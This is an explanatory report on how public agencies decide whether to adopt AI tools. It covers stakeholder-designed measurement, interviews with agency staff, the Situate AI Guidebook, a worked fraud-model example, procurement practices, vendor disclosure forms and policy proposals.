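Someone has to define "harm" or "wellbeing" before anyone can check a measure of it. The validity paper suggests asking experts whether a measure fits its concept. In Kawakami's later work, the people affected help design the measure.

In 2024 Google funded a project by Holstein and Zhu on involving stakeholders early in the design of AI measurements, and Kawakami co-wrote the $75,000 proposal. The project addresses the faulty assumptions developers make when they turn abstract ideas into concrete measures, which often cause AI applications to fail, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS Faculty Receive Google Academic Research Awards*. In June 2025 Kawakami and 11 others organised a tutorial on the subject at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They explain in FAccT's *AI Measurement as a Stakeholder-Engaged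 Design Practice* (2025) that other disciplines already have methods for involving people in measuring things like community "peace" or the quality of services. Kawakami, Zhu and Holstein have since written a framework and research agenda, *AI Measurement as a Participatory Design Practice*, which was under review in early 2026.

Three of the tutorial's organisers also worked on *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026), which shows what this can involve. The study began with a definition of "erasure" that covers statements denying a social group's existence or playing down its suffering. In six workshops, 23 participants wrote their own definitions and sorted examples. They largely agreed with the existing definition but found gaps and unclear boundaries. The researchers didn't give them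 full authority over the definition.

Nguyen and colleagues separate defining a concept from building the instrument that measures it. People without technical training can then argue about the definition, and developers can apply the instrument to many cases without new workshops for each one. Applying it that widely may be difficult, since automating the use of the scoring rubrics remained an open research problem in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a study with three communities.

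For a child welfare agency, this work changes who answers the oracle question. Parents and former foster children might say that harm includes a needless investigation or removal, which the sample answer leaves out. But their participation wouldn't supply missing data. Even if everyone in the hypothetical county agreed on what maltreatment was, its records would still show only removals, and the county would have to collect better evidence or give up on predicting maltreatment.

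## Who decides on AI in public agencies, and how they could deliberate

Good questions about a tool achieve little unless someone with authority has to answer them. Kawakami had already studied the people who use a tool in Allegheny County. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami and colleagues studied the people who commission and build such tools. The title comes from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who in 1972 urged other anthropologists to "study up", or study people with the power to shape society.

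The researchers emailed 19 agencies that had used, dropped or considered AI tools. Three took part, and the researchers interviewed 16 of their employees. Six were directors or managers, six built or evaluated AI, two led frontline staff and two were frontline workers. Kawakami and colleagues suspect that these agencies had thought harder about responsible AI than most, so other agencies may well do worse.

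### Disagreement inside the agency

Leaders in the same agency could hold opposite views of AI. One agency built a risk score for reports of child maltreatment but never used it, because a director objected. The director, who belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent and had once been called into child services, and doubted that the score would have helped. The manager of the developers thought the model would have rated the director's family as extremely low risk. So agencies can already reject a tool, but the decision may depend on who the director is.

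People with less power had less success. One research and development worker had complained for years that the agency's tools served its own targets more than the families', and said colleagues were tired of hearing it.

Managers and developers tended to attribute frontline workers' objections to fear or ignorance, but the workers had other reasons. The managers and developers thought staff expected AI to take their jobs, picked up false ideas from the media and needed convincing. One frontline worker who had helped pilot a tool said its results would only be as good as the data, and that someone had to make sure staff entered the data consistently. People who said the tool only required pushing a button didn't understand the work it added.

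A manager who misunderstands why staff object will choose the wrong remedy. One developer complained that staff stayed worried no matter how often the team promised not to replace them, but such promises won't help someone who is worried about data entry.

The evidence on the workers' side comes from only two frontline workers and two of their leaders, so other staff may really have feared for their jobs. But one of the workers explained why managers might not hear the real complaints. Colleagues in the pilot ran the tool without judging it, perhaps because they were short of time, unsure what feedback the developers wanted or afraid of insulting them.

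### Pressure from vendors and courts, and distance from communities

One city bought a tool that assessed the condition of its roads. A council member noticed that the scores steered investment towards some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked why, the vendor refused to explain because the information was proprietary, so the city couldn't find out whether there was an innocent reason for the pattern. Staff there doubted that tougher contracts would solve the problem, since a vendor could sell to a less demanding customer instead.

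Participants also worried about how AI scores would be used in court. One frontline worker had piloted a tool for deciding whether children in care could go home, and expected lawyers to cite a favourable score even when caseworkers knew of violence or drug use in the home. Some lawyers had advised agencies against building tools because the scores could become evidence in a lawsuit. Several participants wanted legal advice earlier for this reason, but one leader preferred to avoid lawyers because "they only consider the risks and not the benefits."

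Agencies had the least contact with the communities they serve. One agency did get comments on its tools from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Staff at other agencies said they wanted to involve the public but didn't know whom to invite, how to pay them or how to run meetings outside office hours. One developer said that letting a community shape predictive models still felt "a little foreign" in government.

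### The Situate AI Guidebook

The *Situate AI Guidebook* is meant to bring some of these disagreements into the open before an agency commits itself. Kawakami and colleagues designed it between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people from four agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline decision-makers (some of them social work students with field experience) and 11 community advocates. Participants proposed questions that an agency should discuss before going ahead, then commented on those suggested by others.

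The two studies share recruitment and interviews, and a developer's remark about the "mystique" of machine learning appears in both papers. The guidebook therefore responds to the problems described in *Studying Up*, but it isn't independent evidence that those problems are widespread.

Its 132 questions cover four topics.

| Topic | Questions | Who should attend, at a minimum | An example, paraphrased |
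|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | Leaders, AI staff, frontline workers, community members | What evidence shows that the problem exists, and that technology could help? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | AI staff, frontline workers, community members, legal experts | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | AI staff | Have the definitions in the data changed over time? |
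| Organisational governance | 24 | Leaders, AI staff, frontline workers | Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? |

The short list of participants for the data topic is odd because it would exclude the frontline worker who complained about inconsistent data entry. The guidebook also gives "reunification" as an example of a term whose definition changed, and a caseworker may know better than an analyst whether it always meant a child's return to a parent in old records.

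The process has four stages.

1. The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses the topics and decides whom to invite.
2. The group meets to discuss a selection of questions. The guidebook recommends one or two from each subsection, which reduces the 52 on goals to 19, and participants can add or substitute others. The facilitator records disagreements and plans how to get any missing information.
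3. The facilitator writes a report. It gives a recommendation, the main reasons for it, any follow-up tasks and the main counter-arguments, with the agency's answer to each. The group can meet again as it completes the tasks.
4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and opens an online forum for anonymous comments. It then publishes the themes of those comments and what it will do about them.

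Two frontline workers suggested that staff first meet on their own and then take an agreed statement to the larger meeting, because staff might speak more freely that way. One of the two also wanted attendance to be compulsory, because busy staff would otherwise skip the workshops and the volunteers might not be typical of staff.

The researchers originally required everyone to agree on the recommendation. They dropped this rule after participants told them it was impractical, since people in different roles have different values, and unnecessary, since the aim was to understand the disagreements. Without the rule, the process is easier to finish and nobody has to pretend to agree. But the least senior participant also loses the power to block a recommendation. If a caseworker objects, the agency can record the objection and go ahead.

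### A fraud model under discussion

Kawakami and colleagues describe a proposal that such a discussion might have caught early. An agency's leaders asked its developers for a model to "find fraud where there wasn't already suspicion of fraud." One developer struggled to find out what problem the leaders wanted to solve, and felt they had proposed the model because it seemed cool. The developers tried to talk the leaders out of it because they expected too many false alarms, and a fraud investigation is highly intrusive for an innocent person.

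**Goals.** One question in the guidebook is how rare the predicted event is, and how reliably a model could predict it. To see why this matters, suppose that an agency has 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and that the model catches 90 per cent of the fraud but wrongly flags five per cent of the honest cases. It would flag 900 fraudulent cases and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85 per cent of the people flagged would be innocent.

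A better model would help, but even if it wrongly flagged just one per cent of honest cases, 990 of the 1,890 people it flagged would be innocent. The leaders' request also made the task harder, because leaving out cases that already look suspicious probably leaves a group with less fraud. If the fraud rate in that group were 0.2 per cent, the original model would flag 180 fraudulent cases and 4,990 honest ones.

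One question in the guidebook is how to balance false alarms against missed cases. The answer depends on what happens after a flag. 4,950 false flags may be tolerable if a clerk can clear each person in two minutes by checking a pay record, but not if the agency stops people's benefits while it investigates. Michigan's fraud-detection system led to false accusations against about 40,000 residents, according to *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (Frueh, 2025), an article for the National Academies.

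Another question is whether the model suits the available data. The agency's records probably cover only the fraud that somebody suspected and investigated, so nobody could tell from them whether the model caught 90 per cent of the fraud that nobody suspected. The agency could find out by investigating a random sample of unsuspected cases. But with fraud at one per cent, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten frauds, and the agency would have to investigate about 990 honest people to find them.

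**Governance.** The agency also has to decide who will deal with the flags. A team that could investigate 1,000 cases a year would need nearly six years to work through the flags from one run of the model. The real developers also warned that the tool would create more referrals than the agency could investigate.

A group that had worked through these questions could reject the model, ask for a small random check first, or allow it only for flags that a clerk can clear without contacting anyone. But the developers had already seen the main faults without a guidebook. A workshop could have required the leaders to answer the developers' objections, and created a public record of those objections if the leaders went ahead.

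### Can a discussion stop a project?

The design study didn't test whether the guidebook changes decisions. Kawakami and colleagues left that to later research, and the agencies planned to pilot the guidebook. A convincing pilot would need to show that agencies dropped or changed proposals because of the workshops, since participants might enjoy a discussion that had no effect on the decision.

Version 1.0 also has some faults that are apparent without a pilot. Its designers wanted to avoid yes-or-no questions, but the full list includes "Can we mitigate biases in the model?" Several questions appear more than once, so the list has fewer than 132 distinct questions. A few ask whether leaders and middle managers support the tool, which is useful to know but is no reason to build it.

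A bigger weakness is the public's limited role. The guidebook lists community members among the people needed for two of the four topics, but its designers acknowledge that this version can't directly support discussions between agency staff and outsiders. The proposed process guarantees the public a chance to comment at the fourth stage, after the facilitator has written a recommendation. One community advocate warned the researchers that agencies put off public involvement until "the tool is already created". The fourth stage could come before that point, but people would still be responding to a decision that had begun to form without them.

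Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, doubt that better consultation can solve this problem. They analysed 22 documents about AI in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland, and describe a "legibility trap". An agency has to document public participation, so it records what fits its forms, such as comments on data security or the number of meetings. The forms have no place for a demand not to use the system at all. Pandey and Saxena also found no affected families listed as participants in any of the documents. In an evaluation of Allegheny County's process, for example, the "external stakeholders" were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, funders and a judge.

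In Detroit, residents did get a hearing. The activist Tawana Petty told the city council in 2020 that the police were using facial recognition, a racially biased technology, on Black residents while mostly white cities banned it. The council extended the contract anyway. Pandey and Saxena argue that it had treated a charge of racial injustice as one more preference to weigh against public safety. This is the least persuasive part of their case, because an elected council can understand an objection and still vote against it, and the documents can't show whether the council understood Petty's.

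Oakland did better. City law requires the council to approve surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must first consider advice from a separate privacy commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this partial success: an existing legal power to refuse, a reviewing body independent of the agency, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reporting. Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents from it.

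The guidebook doesn't guarantee any of the four. Its questions do call for evidence that a problem exists and that technology could help, which partly puts the burden of proof where it belongs. Its report also has a space for counter-arguments, so an objection to the whole project could at least be recorded. But the agency is meant to write how it has addressed or will address each one, and it is hard to address "don't build this" without stopping the project. Kawakami and colleagues recognise that governing bodies may have to give agencies a reason to use the guidebook properly. Three cities are too few to prove that only legal power works, but they suggest that a discussion inside the agency is a weak safeguard without it.

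### When the agency buys its AI

The guidebook's process is easiest to picture in an agency that builds its own AI tools, but most local governments buy theirs. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities, five of which couldn't develop AI themselves. The cities acquired many tools without the formal process in which vendors compete for a contract. Staff instead used free services, paid for small subscriptions with a city card, accepted donations or joined another government's contract. In some cities, the technology department found out only after the purchase.

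Vendors also added AI to software cities already had, sometimes without a way to turn it off. When this happens, there may be no proposal to discuss. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others couldn't easily give up software their work depended on.

A city that holds a discussion may still lack the facts it needs. It can judge whether it has a problem worth solving, but only the vendor can answer many of the questions about data. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often refused to answer. Some cities also had to sign a contract before they could try the product.

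One remedy is to make vendors fill in a standard form. San José founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 after struggling to get information from vendors, and more than 850 agencies had joined by September 2025, as Frueh reports. The coalition's AI FactSheet has 23 questions for vendors, on topics including training data and accuracy. Kawakami examined the barriers facing such documents in a 2024 study. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 22 received the lowest score for what they disclosed about training data. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

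Vendors often treated the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes the answers where competitors and customers can read them. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. An agency can use a vague answer to decide what to ask next, and can treat a refusal to answer as a warning, if it is free to turn the vendor down.

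That freedom varied between cities. One city's policy required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told the official in charge that basic performance information was proprietary, she rejected the product. Reviewers elsewhere asked similar questions but had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

### Two proposals for governments

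Kawakami's own policy proposal mainly addresses the shortage of expertise. In *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity*, Kawakami, Holstein and Zhu (2025) propose that the federal government expand an existing AI centre at the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of its purchasing. Experts from government, universities and civil society would train groups of state and local employees, who would take what they learned back to their agencies. The experts would help these employees define their needs, choose between bids and draft contracts, and an online library would let agencies share contracts and advice.

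This would help with a city employee's complaint in *Studying Up* that federal guidelines assume cities have specialists they can't afford, such as algorithm auditors. It would help less with vendors that refuse to answer questions. The centre would advise agencies, which wouldn't need its approval. The same city employee wanted federal requirements for vendors, so that vendors couldn't avoid a strict city by selling to a lenient one. Another suggestion was to make vendors share liability when their tools lead to lawsuits.

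In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch argue that too many officials accept claims about AI's benefits and go straight to deciding how to introduce it. They want states to adopt a consistent process for first deciding whether to use AI at all. Kawakami and her co-authors also recommend this step, though the overlap doesn't show that their work inspired Ozer and Hirsch.

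Researchers who advised state and local governments through the National Academies also told them to start with the problem. Frueh quotes one of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who warned against asking, "How can we bring AI to this?" But he also urged agencies to experiment, because they need to learn how a system behaves in their own setting. Participants in an early workshop can't learn that, but they could approve a small trial and decide which results would end it, before the agency has spent so much that stopping is difficult. If the agency buys the tool, it would also need a contract that lets it leave after the trial.
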